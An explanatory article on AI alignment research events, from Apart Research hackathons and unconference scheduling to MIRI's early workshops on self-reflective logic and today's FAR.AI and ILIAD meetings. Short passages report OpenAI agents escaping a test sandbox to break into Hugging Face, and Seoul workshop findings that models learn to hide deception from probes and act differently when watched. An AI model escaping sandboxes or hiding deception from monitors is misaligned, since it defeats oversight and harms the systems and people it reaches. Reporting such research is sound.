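# Research Retreats, Workshops and Unconferences in AI Alignment

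## What is a research retreat, and how does it differ from a hackathon for newcomers?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Most alignment researchers work much as others in machine learning do. They train or test a model, measure what it does and write up the result. Agent foundations is a smaller, more abstract branch that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, decide and model themselves. One of its long-standing problems is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent.

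People in this field sometimes meet for a few days to work together, and these meetings go by several names. At a research workshop, an invited or selected group works on or discusses a set of research problems. A retreat is residential, so participants also eat and stay together. At an unconference, the participants propose and lead most of the sessions. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for AISUM25, an AI safety unconference in Melbourne, attendees pitch sessions they want to run or want someone else to run, everyone votes, and the organisers build a timetable from the votes. A hackathon is a short, usually open event in which teams build a small project to a deadline, often for judging.

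These labels overlap because they describe different aspects of an event. "Retreat" refers to the lodging, "unconference" to who sets the programme, and "hackathon" to what is due at the end. In Florianópolis, Brazil, the hosts of one site of Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* advertised a three-day "coliving sprint" in a village surrounded by nature, which makes it both a hackathon and a retreat. "Workshop" is the loosest term. The nonprofit FAR.AI used it for a July event that brought nearly 200 people together for a day of talks, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), while at academic conferences it means a side meeting with papers and posters.

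It is more useful to distinguish events by their purpose. Some are for working on a problem together, like the workshops that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran between 2012 and 2018 on the mathematics of agents. Others are for exchanging ideas, as in Seoul. Hackathons for newcomers are mainly meant to help people enter the field, so a weekend that produces a poor report but a lasting interest in alignment may still have succeeded. Evidence about how well an event serves one purpose is a poor guide to how well it would serve another. For example, the fact that people enjoyed a day of talks is not evidence that four of them could have settled a conjecture together.

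### How the two formats differ

The contrast is sharpest between a retreat for joint research and a hackathon for newcomers. They usually differ like this:

| | Retreat for joint research | Hackathon for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Invitation, or an application that organisers review | Open sign-up, usually free |
| Prior knowledge | Expected | Not required |
| Who chooses the problem | Participants, within a broad area | Organisers set a topic and tracks; teams pick a question inside them |
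| Length | A few days to a week or more | Usually a weekend |
| Expected output | Notes, a sharper question, a collaboration, sometimes a paper | A short report, often with code, due at a fixed hour |
| Judging | Usually none | Scores, feedback and prizes |
| What follows | Whatever the participants arrange | A longer programme for the best teams |

Events with selective admission also expect more prior knowledge. AISUM25's organisers had room for only about 50 people, chose them by application and warned that there would be little introductory material, because they wanted to get into technical detail. A beginner there would have to either keep quiet or ask the others to stop and explain. By contrast, Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs most of the hackathons discussed here, accepts beginners. Its next one, on 11–13 December 2026, is free, and people who sign up can tick "No prior experience".

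In the brief for that event, Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), the organisers also settle much of the problem in advance. The subject is how to distinguish an AI agent acting on its own from one that a human is steering. Teams can collect examples of real agent activity, simulate agents of a known type, or build methods for telling the types apart. They choose their own question and method within those tracks and must submit a PDF report by the end of Sunday. At a research retreat, finding a question is often a large part of the work.

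Length is the least reliable of these differences. The AI Alignment Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon* runs for six days, from 7 to 12 December 2026, which is as long as many retreats.

### Apart Research's hackathons

Apart Research calls its hackathons "sprints". Its *About* page lists more than 50 sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects so far, or about five participants per project. Teams are often smaller than that, so the participant count probably includes people who signed up or started but never submitted anything.

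A minority of participants continue after the hackathon. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025), a funding appeal on Apart's behalf, described the route from a 48-hour hackathon to four to six weeks in a programme called the Studio, where a team turns its idea into a research proposal, and then to a fellowship of four to six months. Apart had supported 45 hackathon participants in the Studio since December 2024. Over its whole history, its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications, and it counted 30 placements at other organisations.

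These figures can't be turned into a rate because the appeal doesn't give the number of hackathon participants for the months in which the Studio took its 45. The appeal also lists only 485 reports for more than 5,000 participants, about half the ratio on Apart's current page. Either teams have since become much more likely to submit, or the older count of reports was already out of date.

The AI Incident Response Sprint of 11–13 September 2026 is an example of one of these weekends. Apart ran it with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, online and at local sites. According to *AI Incident Response Sprint* (2026), allai.events' listing for the Toronto site, participants were to turn public evidence about a July break-in into response methods that defenders and regulators could use. OpenAI agents had escaped a testing sandbox and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform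 for sharing AI models. The sprint required no background in incident response.

Schipper (2026), one of the judges, reported in *Eight reports, one bar* that there were 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Schipper was assigned eight entries, each estimated to take twenty to thirty minutes, including written feedback. Judges scored every report from one to five on impact and innovation, quality of execution, and clarity of presentation, using a scale Apart had published in advance. A 3 meant "solid hackathon work", the standard of a competent team over a weekend, and Apart expected at most 5 to 10 per cent of projects to earn a 5 on any one score. The teams received the critiques without the judge's name.

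Schipper gave no 5s. Five of the eight reports at first scored below 3 on execution, and Schipper thought two of the eight held up, which the post calls normal for a weekend batch. Before submitting the scores, Schipper ran a short script to compare the first four reports with the last four and found that the average presentation score had risen from 2.50 to 3.25. With four reports in each half, that is a difference of three points in total, and the later reports could have been clearer. But Schipper reread the first four and found that the initial reading of two had been too harsh. Accurate scoring matters beyond the prizes because Apart selects people for its longer programmes based on what they produce.

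### What a deadline does to a problem

A weekend deadline works well when the question can be narrowed to fit the time. The Global South hackathon had two sites in Mexico, where one team's project was a benchmark of alignment failures in regional Spanish slang. In a project like this, the team knows on Friday roughly what an answer would look like. It writes a set of prompts, runs them through a model and counts the failures. If time runs short, it can use fewer prompts and still get a result.

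Newcomers often need help finding a research question small enough to finish. AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* describes a three-hour rehearsal on the first day, which showed that many participants expected to ship a product. Mentors then had the rest of the weekend to steer them towards manageable research questions.

A badly posed problem can't be cut down to fit a hackathon. Suppose a group wants to know what it would mean for an AI system to defer to its users when the users do not know what they want. Before anyone can measure or prove anything, the group has to decide what "defer" means, and its first few definitions will probably be wrong. Completing part of that work does not give the group a partial answer. A team with a report due on Sunday night would sensibly settle on a definition by Friday evening and measure that, which produces a tidy report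 but leaves the original problem unresolved. The best use of the three days might have been to discover that the question should be dropped, but it is hard to see how a judge with half an hour per report would score that.

Testing this argument about fit would require comparing work on the same problem in both formats. The argument is at least consistent with how Apart Research organises its work. Alongside its weekend sprints, Apart lists a separate set of programmes, called Grand Challenges, for "hard open problems in AI safety".

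But difficulty alone is no reason to avoid a deadline. The organisers of the Caltech Mathathon (2026) planned to give a hundred teams frontier AI models and 40 hours in October to work on open conjectures. Mathematicians already agree on what would settle a conjecture, even a very hard one. Checking the answers takes longer, so the organisers planned a second round of prizes for after mathematicians had had time to verify the results. If AI models keep making well-posed problems faster to solve, more of those problems will fit into a weekend, and the strongest remaining reason to hold a slower meeting will be to pose new ones.

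### The case for hackathons

Hackathons can be worthwhile even if most of the reports are weak, because they let in people whom a selective retreat would turn away. At the Mexican sites, 106 people registered and 65 attended, mostly students or people early in their careers. None of them had done AI safety research before. The organisers ran the event mainly in Spanish, which they believe removed a real barrier. Four of the 19 projects submitted reached the top half of the global ranking, as one might expect of beginners. Apart accepted one project into its fellowship.

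They are also cheap. AI Safety México spent about $35 per attendee over three days, with free venues and volunteer organisers. In its funding appeal, Apart put the cost of a new hackathon at about $12,500 for more than 300 people, or roughly $40 each.

Hackathons also help find talent. JaimeRV argues that a physicist or an engineer can use a weekend to find out whether alignment research suits them, without moving city or leaving a job, and that organisers learn more from a piece of work than from a CV. Apart deliberately admits many people and expects most to leave after the first stage. The fundraising appeal names people who succeeded this way, including Sami Jawhar, who joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, largely because of a hackathon project. Fundraisers naturally choose such cases, which are good evidence that the process can find capable people but don't show how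 many it misses or how many would have entered the field another way.

Taking part in an open event can also lead to an invitation to a selective one. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* that Apart's January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects from 26 countries. The organisers of a research workshop in Paris the next month then invited the top teams to present posters. The same paper describes precautions for an open event that a closed meeting mostly avoids. For an April hackathon on biosecurity, the organisers planned to review every submission for dangerous information before releasing it, and they ruled out tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures.

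### Where the boundary blurs

In mid-August 2019, the EA Hotel in Blackpool, a guesthouse in the north of England for people working on charitable and research projects, hosted two AI safety events. These were the Learning-by-doing AI Safety Workshop and the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU), whose participants set the programme. At least one person attended both. Living together for a few days can help beginners as well as research groups, and the same person may want both kinds of event in a single summer.

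*Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0* describes a week-long retreat held from 23 to 29 June 2025 in Ooty, a hill town in southern India. Twenty-five people applied, and the two organisers held separate video calls with applicants before choosing 15, who each contributed about $35. One stated aim was to start a community concerned with gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence to AI bit by bit without any single takeover. The timetable included introductory talks on machine learning and AI safety, debates about timelines, a forecasting session and private one-to-one meetings, along with yoga, hiking and a campfire.

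Some of the most tangible products came from the most hackathon-like part of the week, the coding sessions with AI tools. Participants built a timer to stop people talking for too long, and a game that simulates how officials and others respond to AI misinformation during an election. The open-ended sessions went less smoothly. A shared document on threat models helped the group find its main disagreements, but the discussion "went too broad rather than deep", and participants spent a good deal of the week discussing how to structure the events.

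The larger difficulty was the participants' uneven experience. The organisers had screened applicants for enthusiasm and fit but set no technical prerequisites, so speakers kept returning to basic concepts. This slowed the experienced participants, while newcomers could not follow the more advanced discussions. For future retreats, the organisers recommended either requiring a certain level of prior knowledge or running parallel tracks, perhaps with a buddy system.

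## What did MIRI's early research workshops do, and what came out of them?

MIRI's research workshops grew out of an experiment with four people. From 11 to 18 November 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI met Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, to study how a system can reason about its own reasoning. Several attempts failed before one worked, just after the meeting was due to end. MIRI announced a draft paper the following March in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The paper was later titled *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

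### The result of November 2012

The work grew out of a worry about AI systems that rewrite their own code. Suppose such a system accepts a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will behave well. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the old version has to prove that those conclusions will be true. If both use the same proof system, the old version has to prove that its own proofs lead only to true conclusions. But by Löb's theorem, a standard proof system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only for those X that it can already prove. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle.

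In 1936, Alfred Tarski published a related theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. A language that could would contain the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which is true if and only if it is false.

The four researchers replaced truth with probability. They wrote P(φ) for the probability that a system gives to a sentence φ, and included a symbol for P in the system's language so that its sentences could describe the system's own probabilities. Perfect self-knowledge is still impossible. Take the sentence "my probability is below 1". If its probability were below 1, a system with perfect self-knowledge would be certain of that, and therefore certain of the sentence, which would make the probability 1. But if the probability were 1, the system would be certain of that too, and therefore certain that the sentence is false.

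So they asked for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1

In words, if a sentence's probability is strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is. Since a and b can be arbitrarily close, the system has accurate information about its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness.

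Suppose the sentence "my probability is below one half" had probability 0.4. That lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.5, so the system would be certain that the probability is below one half, and the sentence's probability would have to be 1, not 0.4. If the probability were 0.6, the system would be certain that it is above one half, so the sentence's probability would have to be 0. The same argument excludes every value except one half. It fails at one half because an interval with one half strictly inside it can't also end at one half. The system is certain that the probability is extremely close to one half but can't tell on which side. It gives even odds to "just below", which matches the sentence's probability of one half.

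The four used a fixed-point theorem to show that the rule can hold for all sentences at once, not just for one well-behaved sentence. For any candidate assignment of probabilities, they considered all the assignments that give probability 1 to the facts about that candidate. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, which means that it gives probability 1 to the facts about itself. The proof does not provide a way to compute such an assignment. It also did not remove the Löbian obstacle. MIRI suggested that a similar approach might work there but said that nobody had yet explored it.

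### Five workshops in 2013

This success persuaded MIRI to make workshops a main part of its research. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, listed three aims for the workshops: to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to the field, and make progress on open problems in "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for what most people now call alignment.

| 2013 workshop | People | Length | Topic | Main output |
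|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, Berkeley | 12, only 5 throughout | 3 weeks | Many open problems at once | Progress on three problems, including a paper on cooperation |
| July, Berkeley | 8 | 1 week | Uncertainty about mathematics; the Löbian obstacle | A proof that one kind of learning can fail |
| September, Berkeley | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory | New well-posed problems |
| November, Oxford | 11 | 1 week | As in July | Partial results, continued in December |
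| December, Berkeley | 13 | 1 week | As in July | Seven technical reports |

In April, MIRI tried as many problems with as many people as it could, to learn which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute. Participants improved the 2012 result and an approach by Benya Fallenstein, then at the University of Vienna, to the Löbian obstacle. Their extension of earlier work by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire led to the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

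In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. LaVictoire's players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Two such programs cooperate with each other, which follows from Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system can prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, so both do. A program that always defects can't exploit such a player, which defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate.

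MIRI then moved to smaller workshops with a narrower focus, although Muehlhauser judged that the first, in July, made less progress per day. Its main result concerned learning about mathematics from examples. A single counterexample could refute the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so a long run of successes is some evidence for it. No single number could refute the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the participants proved that a system can become nearly certain of every true claim of the first kind and still give some true claims of the second kind a probability that approaches zero.

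The September workshop produced less tangible results. Participants brainstormed well-posed problems in decision theory and made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. They also invented puzzles, including an "Ultimate Newcomb's Problem", a variant of the thought experiment in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the player's choice.

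Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would address. The tutorials took up a large share of the week, but they let people who had never seen the problems contribute. They also let experts come for only the first day, as seven did. One of them, the mathematician Nik Weaver, presented a response on the first day of the December workshop to a paper that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had published in June.

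Earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so participants in the December workshop set aside time during the event and in the days after it to write rough drafts quickly. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) presented seven of them the following week. One problem they addressed was how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. If a property holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10^100, a sensible reasoner should be about 90 per cent confident that it holds for an arbitrary number in that range. The best earlier proposal, by workshop participant Abram Demski, failed this test.

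The December workshop produced seven reports in one week. MIRI acknowledged that several of them built on work from the July and November workshops, and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others did in between, so comparing the workshops by number of reports is unfair to the earlier two. Five people wrote the seven reports between them, and Fallenstein wrote three.

### What MIRI learned

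Thirty-five researchers attended at least one workshop in 2013. Attendance across the five workshops totaled 55, so 20 of those were repeat visits. Fifteen of the 35 researchers had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics, and only three were assistant professors or above. Between June and December, 227 people sent serious applications for future workshops. MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Of those 60, 23 had already attended a workshop. About half of the 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before, so the application form was reaching people MIRI's staff would probably not have thought to invite.

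When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were that they had come, the median answer was 8.5 out of 10. That is encouraging if MIRI wanted them to return, but it doesn't measure the research.

The workshops helped MIRI hire people, as it had intended. Muehlhauser expected to hire two of the year's participants in the first half of 2014, and later participant lists show that several more moved to MIRI, including LaVictoire and Demski. Nate Soares, then at Google, improved his mathematics with textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses and attended the December workshop. By 2016 he was MIRI's executive director.

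Muehlhauser also thought that MIRI had produced about as much public research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. But MIRI had spent most of those years on outreach and had not tried to publish much technical work. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012, most of it unpublished, than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013.

Disappointingly little independent work followed the workshops. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had few publications. Muehlhauser thought more experienced researchers would have known more of the related results and been better at writing papers for peer review. The leading researchers MIRI hoped to attract often complained that its work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

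One piece of follow-on work, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, grew out of discussions at a local workshop in Seattle, whose host tried to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. But much of the continuing work came from people who were already involved. By October 2013, Christiano had given a talk at Harvard on a newer version of the 2012 result and was preparing a journal article, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of a discussion between MIRI's leaders and some of their critics.

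MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had done better in this respect with a decision theory workshop in March 2010, which led to a mailing list. According to Muehlhauser, much of the then-recent progress on the decision theories MIRI favoured came from that list, mostly from people outside the organisation. Having a place to continue the discussion may have mattered more than anything the participants settled at the workshop.

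### From long workshops to weekends

In May 2014 MIRI brought together nine veterans of earlier workshops for nine days, rather than recruiting new people. All nine could start work without an introduction to the field.

In 2015 MIRI went back to running workshops for newcomers, with six introductory ones between May and August. Each lasted three days and had nine to eleven participants. Three covered decision theory, two covered uncertainty about logical statements, and one covered how an agent can trust a successor that is smarter than it is. Yudkowsky attended all six, as did Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Soares, who had first come to a MIRI workshop as outsiders in 2013. The participants began projects and usually reported them in online posts rather than papers.

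From 2016 to 2018, nearly all the workshops lasted two or three days, and the subjects broadened. In May and June 2016, MIRI held four workshops as part of a colloquium series, each with 14 to 20 people, on topics such as making AI systems transparent and making them fail gracefully. Four more, from August 2016 to April 2017, were for researchers with a background in machine learning. In November 2017, a group met to compare MIRI's research with Christiano's. The last workshop on MIRI's list, in July 2018, was for research interns from MIRI and a Berkeley centre.

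The list gives topics for these later meetings but hardly any results. One plausible reason is that MIRI by then employed several researchers who could work on a hard problem together all year, so it no longer needed workshops for that. A weekend is long enough for introductions and comparing approaches, though it would have been too short for the work of the four people who met in 2012.

### Was it the right problem?

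The main dispute over the 2012 result was about whether it mattered for AI; nobody in it said the mathematics was wrong. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student whom MIRI had listed as a participant in the April workshop, called the result interesting but oversold. Steinhardt argued that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and asked why AI systems should be different. Steinhardt added that programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method can do so for every program.

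Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's significance. But he argued that people's ability to reason about themselves does not explain how they do it. No formal theory yet captured the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and he considered that gap worth studying. He described this work as "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution". Muehlhauser answered that the result was among the most important from MIRI's first workshops, but that this did not make it a breakthrough in logic. Steinhardt then conceded that a quick search had turned up no other clear examples of overselling.

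The disagreement about relevance remained. Fallenstein imagined a digital copy of Steinhardt making billions of small changes to itself, and doubted that anything short of formal proof could give enough confidence in each one. Fallenstein also objected that Steinhardt's point about programs missed the problem. MIRI was worried that the most obvious design for a self-modifying system requires the system to trust its own proofs, which Löb's theorem rules out. Steinhardt suggested a less naive design, such as one that makes only changes that are easy to check or that come with a proof of safety. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from requiring such a proof, and that the trouble with this requirement was not that some safe changes would be impossible to prove safe. Steinhardt's alternative seems more practical, but it is unclear how much a system could improve by making only changes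 that are easy to check.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, asked eight outside academics and its own technical advisers, including Christiano and Steinhardt, to review MIRI's wider research programme. They considered five papers and results from 2015 and 2016, so the review did not assess the early workshops. It is still relevant to whom the workshops brought in, because each of the five had at least one author who had first attended a workshop as an outsider.

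Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". According to Open Philanthropy, its advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce a comparable amount in one to three years, and that a supervised one would do substantially more in that time. This fits Muehlhauser's complaint three years earlier that the workshops attracted bright young people but few experienced researchers. The clearest exception to the reviewers' assessment was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had both attended the Oxford workshop. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it.

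The advisers also doubted the research's relevance. They agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the path the field has since taken. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 because it was unsure of its assessment and valued MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment. The grant was about a third of what Open Philanthropy would have given in a year to support MIRI's maximum growth. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

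In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with the reviewers that two of the papers were not particularly compelling on their own, but said their value lay in the attempt to combine them. One gave a way to respect logical relations between mathematical claims, the other gave a way to learn from patterns in them, and the simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible. Soares did not expect advanced AI to be built on logic either. MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for describing claims about what programs do. Soares thought the deeper disagreement was over how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

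Trying to combine the papers led to the result that MIRI considered its best. The outside academics had not seen it because MIRI had not yet written it up. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, 2016) treats each mathematical sentence as a stock that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and treats the stock's price as the sentence's probability. The prices are reasonable if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Scott Garrabrant had come from UCLA to the first introductory workshop in May 2015, and was at MIRI by the following year.

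Open Philanthropy later gave much more, committing $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). It added $2.65 million in 2019, and MIRI's plans for that money still included workshops for computer scientists.

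## How are today's events organised?

A series of meetings on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh is a close successor to MIRI's workshops. The March 2025 meeting offered 30 to 40 places over five days. Its call for applications, *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, lists 17 possible topics, including updateless decision theory and logical inductors, which MIRI's researchers had worked on for years. About 35 people were due to attend the third meeting, from 2 to 6 March 2026, according to Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*.

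Iliad, the group behind the 2026 meeting, also holds a larger summer unconference at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. It covers mathematical approaches to alignment more broadly. About 120 people attended the first, called ILIAD, in 2024. The organisers planned the second, ODYSSEY, for more than 100 people in August 2025. They expected 150 to 200 at the third, AENEID, in August 2026, according to ILIAD's *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*.

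FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops are shorter and cover most of the field, including governance. The first drew 80 machine learning researchers to San Francisco in February 2023, according to FAR.AI's list of *Past Events*. There were 160 people in Santa Cruz in October 2024 and over 300 in San Diego in December 2025. The next two were smaller, with more than 200 people in London in March 2026 and nearly 200 in Seoul that July. The San Diego workshop came just before NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, so many potential participants were travelling there anyway. The smaller numbers since then need not mean interest is falling.

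| | Carnegie Mellon | ILIAD and ODYSSEY | FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 35 | 100 to 120 | 80 to just over 300 |
| Length | 5 days | 5 days | 1 or 2 days |
| Subject | Mathematics of agents | Alignment theory | Most of alignment, including governance |
| Programme | Talks and breakout sessions | Participants' own sessions, plus organised tracks | Mainly talks and panels |
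| Public results | Organisers invite papers | Reviewed proceedings | Recordings and written summaries |

### Selection and size

None of these events is open to anyone who turns up. When a student in Pittsburgh asked whether to apply for the 2026 meeting despite having nothing to contribute, Iliad encouraged them to apply but warned that space was limited. FAR.AI asks people to fill in an expression-of-interest form, and one newcomer to its London workshop, Lim (2026), in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, found the bar to attend higher than expected. An "invite-only" event may still take applications from people without a contact. FAR.AI used the term for its *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* in Massachusetts in September 2026, but let people apply.

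A narrow subject also limits who attends, since few people will spend a week on logical induction unless they already know something about it. Participants can therefore start from a shared vocabulary. But a group of specialists may include nobody who doubts that their problem matters, and the main dispute over MIRI's early work was whether its problems mattered.

Overlapping dates made this worse in 2026. FAR.AI's London workshop took place on 2 and 3 March, the first two days of the Carnegie Mellon meeting in Pittsburgh. In London, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals were disconnected from how people train and deploy AI systems. He wanted theorists to produce testable predictions and take computing costs into account, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Many of the people who could have used that advice, or argued with it, were probably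 at the Pittsburgh meeting.

Size affects whom participants can meet. At a five-day event with 35 people, a participant can talk to everyone else by meeting seven people a day. In San Diego, a participant who skipped every talk and spent eight hours a day in half-hour one-to-ones would have met 32 people in two days, or about a tenth of those present. Meetings at a large event therefore need some planning. FAR.AI set aside time for breakout discussions and one-to-ones in San Diego, according to its page for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop*. In Singapore, it set aside time for office hours. Iliad's announcements don't mention booked one-to-ones, but these are less necessary when participants spend five days together.

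A larger event is better for someone seeking a collaborator with an unusual skill, because more candidates are there, but it is less useful to a group trying to agree on a definition. FAR.AI holds smaller events for specialised subjects, including a one-day meeting of roughly 25 researchers on AI deception in February 2026, listed on its *FAR.AI Staff* page. An earlier specialised workshop, in Berkeley in April 2024, led to a position paper on "Guaranteed Safe AI", a family of approaches that aim for quantitative safety guarantees.

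### Talks, free time and length

FAR.AI fills most of its programme with talks. Its two-day London event included three opening and keynote talks, 12 main talks and 19 lightning talks. The Singapore workshop of April 2025 had over 40 presentations in one day, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). About twenty of them were five-minute lightning talks, which are long enough to describe a result and persuade someone to read the paper, but hardly long enough to explain a proof or find a mistake in it.

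The advantage is that listeners can connect work from different parts of the field. In Seoul, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI described experiments that penalised deception during training using probes, detectors that read a model's internal states. A stronger penalty mostly taught the model to hide its deception. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported that models changed their behaviour as the stated chance of being watched rose. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* notes that both results suggest a safety test becomes unreliable when a model has a reason to defeat it. Someone working on only one of the two methods could learn in one day that the other had a similar weakness.

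Iliad leaves more of the time to participants, but in 2024 it also ran organised tracks alongside their sessions. Jesse Hoogland led one on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how systems such as neural networks learn, and Daniel Herrmann led another on agent foundations. In the announcement for ILIAD, the organisers reassured applicants that "freedom can be scary" and promised plenty of organised sessions. Because the event lasts five days, a participant can hear an idea on Monday, propose a session about it on Tuesday and return to it on Thursday after finding a problem. But nobody ensures that the sessions cover the field, and participants lose an hour when a session is poor.

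Shorter events are easier for busy people to attend, especially when held alongside a conference. FAR.AI held its Singapore workshop the day before ICLR and its Seoul workshop alongside ICML, both major machine learning conferences. This saves participants a journey and helps FAR.AI reach researchers who would not travel overseas for an alignment event alone. The drawback is that discussions have to stop when the main conference begins, whereas participants at a standalone event can more easily stay on to finish them.

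### How an unconference timetable is made

Letting participants set the programme takes some organising. *What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference* is one of the few detailed accounts, and describes an event at the University of Melbourne in September 2023. The organisers decided to hold it only six weeks beforehand, so that people coming to the city for another conference could attend. About 60 people registered and 41 came.

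The event ran from 11 a.m. to 4 p.m. in four rooms. For the first hour and a half, people arrived, ate lunch and made the timetable:

1. They wrote the titles of sessions they wanted to attend on sticky notes and put them on a whiteboard.
2. They grouped similar ideas, and people volunteered to lead sessions that had no leader.
3. Each person had three votes, though not everyone voted.
4. The organisers put the sessions with the most votes into the available rooms and times, dropping ideas that had no leader or no votes.
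5. They posted a paper copy of the programme in each room, and people could move between sessions at will.

The resulting programme had 18 sessions. A debate on whether to have a moratorium on AI received the most votes (nine), followed by a session on the human-like features of language models (seven). Three sessions got one vote each. With four rooms, 18 sessions need at least five time slots, so each could last at most 42 minutes in the three and a half hours available. That is enough time to discuss the case for a moratorium, but not to do much research.

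Vote totals are also an imperfect basis for a timetable, because they do not show which sessions the same people want to attend. Suppose that most of the seven people who voted for the language model session had also voted for the debate. The two sessions should then run at different times, but the organisers could learn this only from the individual ballots. In Melbourne two years later, the organisers of AISUM25 described making the timetable as "constrained optimisation", since they had to give people as much as possible of what they wanted within the available rooms and times.

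Organisers could instead collect proposals and votes online before the event, which would give them longer to avoid clashes and give session leaders time to prepare. It would also have saved part of the 90 minutes at the 2023 event, which was almost a third of the day. But nearly a third of those who registered never came. Their votes would have shaped a programme for other people, and some of them might have been due to lead sessions. Early voting also leaves out ideas that people have only after they meet. According to *AI Safety Unconference Melbourne 2025*, the AISUM25 organisers compromised by inviting proposals both beforehand and on the day, but holding the vote on the day. They also planned to open with two short talks, one technical and one on policy, to give everyone some shared context.

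After the 2023 event, the organisers called their scheduling messy and said it had confused some people. Some of the 20 participants who answered a survey wanted more structure planned in advance and more expert facilitation. But the organisers were pleased with the breadth of the programme and the quality of the sessions. They thought an event of one or two full days would have better justified the work of arranging it. An hour and a half of scheduling would matter much less at a five-day conference like Iliad's.

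### Privacy and recordings

FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* was off the record by default, including messages on its online platforms, according to the event page. Journalists could report a conversation only if the other person explicitly agreed. Speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record, and FAR.AI told the audience which sessions were public. Such rules probably matter more at these workshops than at a meeting of mathematicians, because employees of competing AI companies attend alongside government officials. An engineer is more likely to admit that a safeguard failed if the remark won't be reported.

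FAR.AI publishes recordings of talks and usually a written summary. The summaries of the San Diego and London workshops came out two weeks after the events, and the one for Seoul took about three weeks. People who did not attend can therefore quickly learn what the speakers had prepared, but much less about the private conversations, which are one of the main reasons to gather people in one place. For example, a recording of a talk would not show that someone refuted the speaker's idea over lunch afterwards.

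### ILIAD's proceedings

Iliad tried a slower way to record results. It asked participants in its 2024 conference to submit papers, which it sent out for review and published together. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (ILIAD, 2025) explains that academic journals and conferences were not good venues for conceptual and mathematical work on alignment. Some academics considered the work on alignment forums sloppy and ignorant of earlier research, while some alignment researchers considered academia slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers thought both sides had a point and hoped that reviewed proceedings could bring them together.

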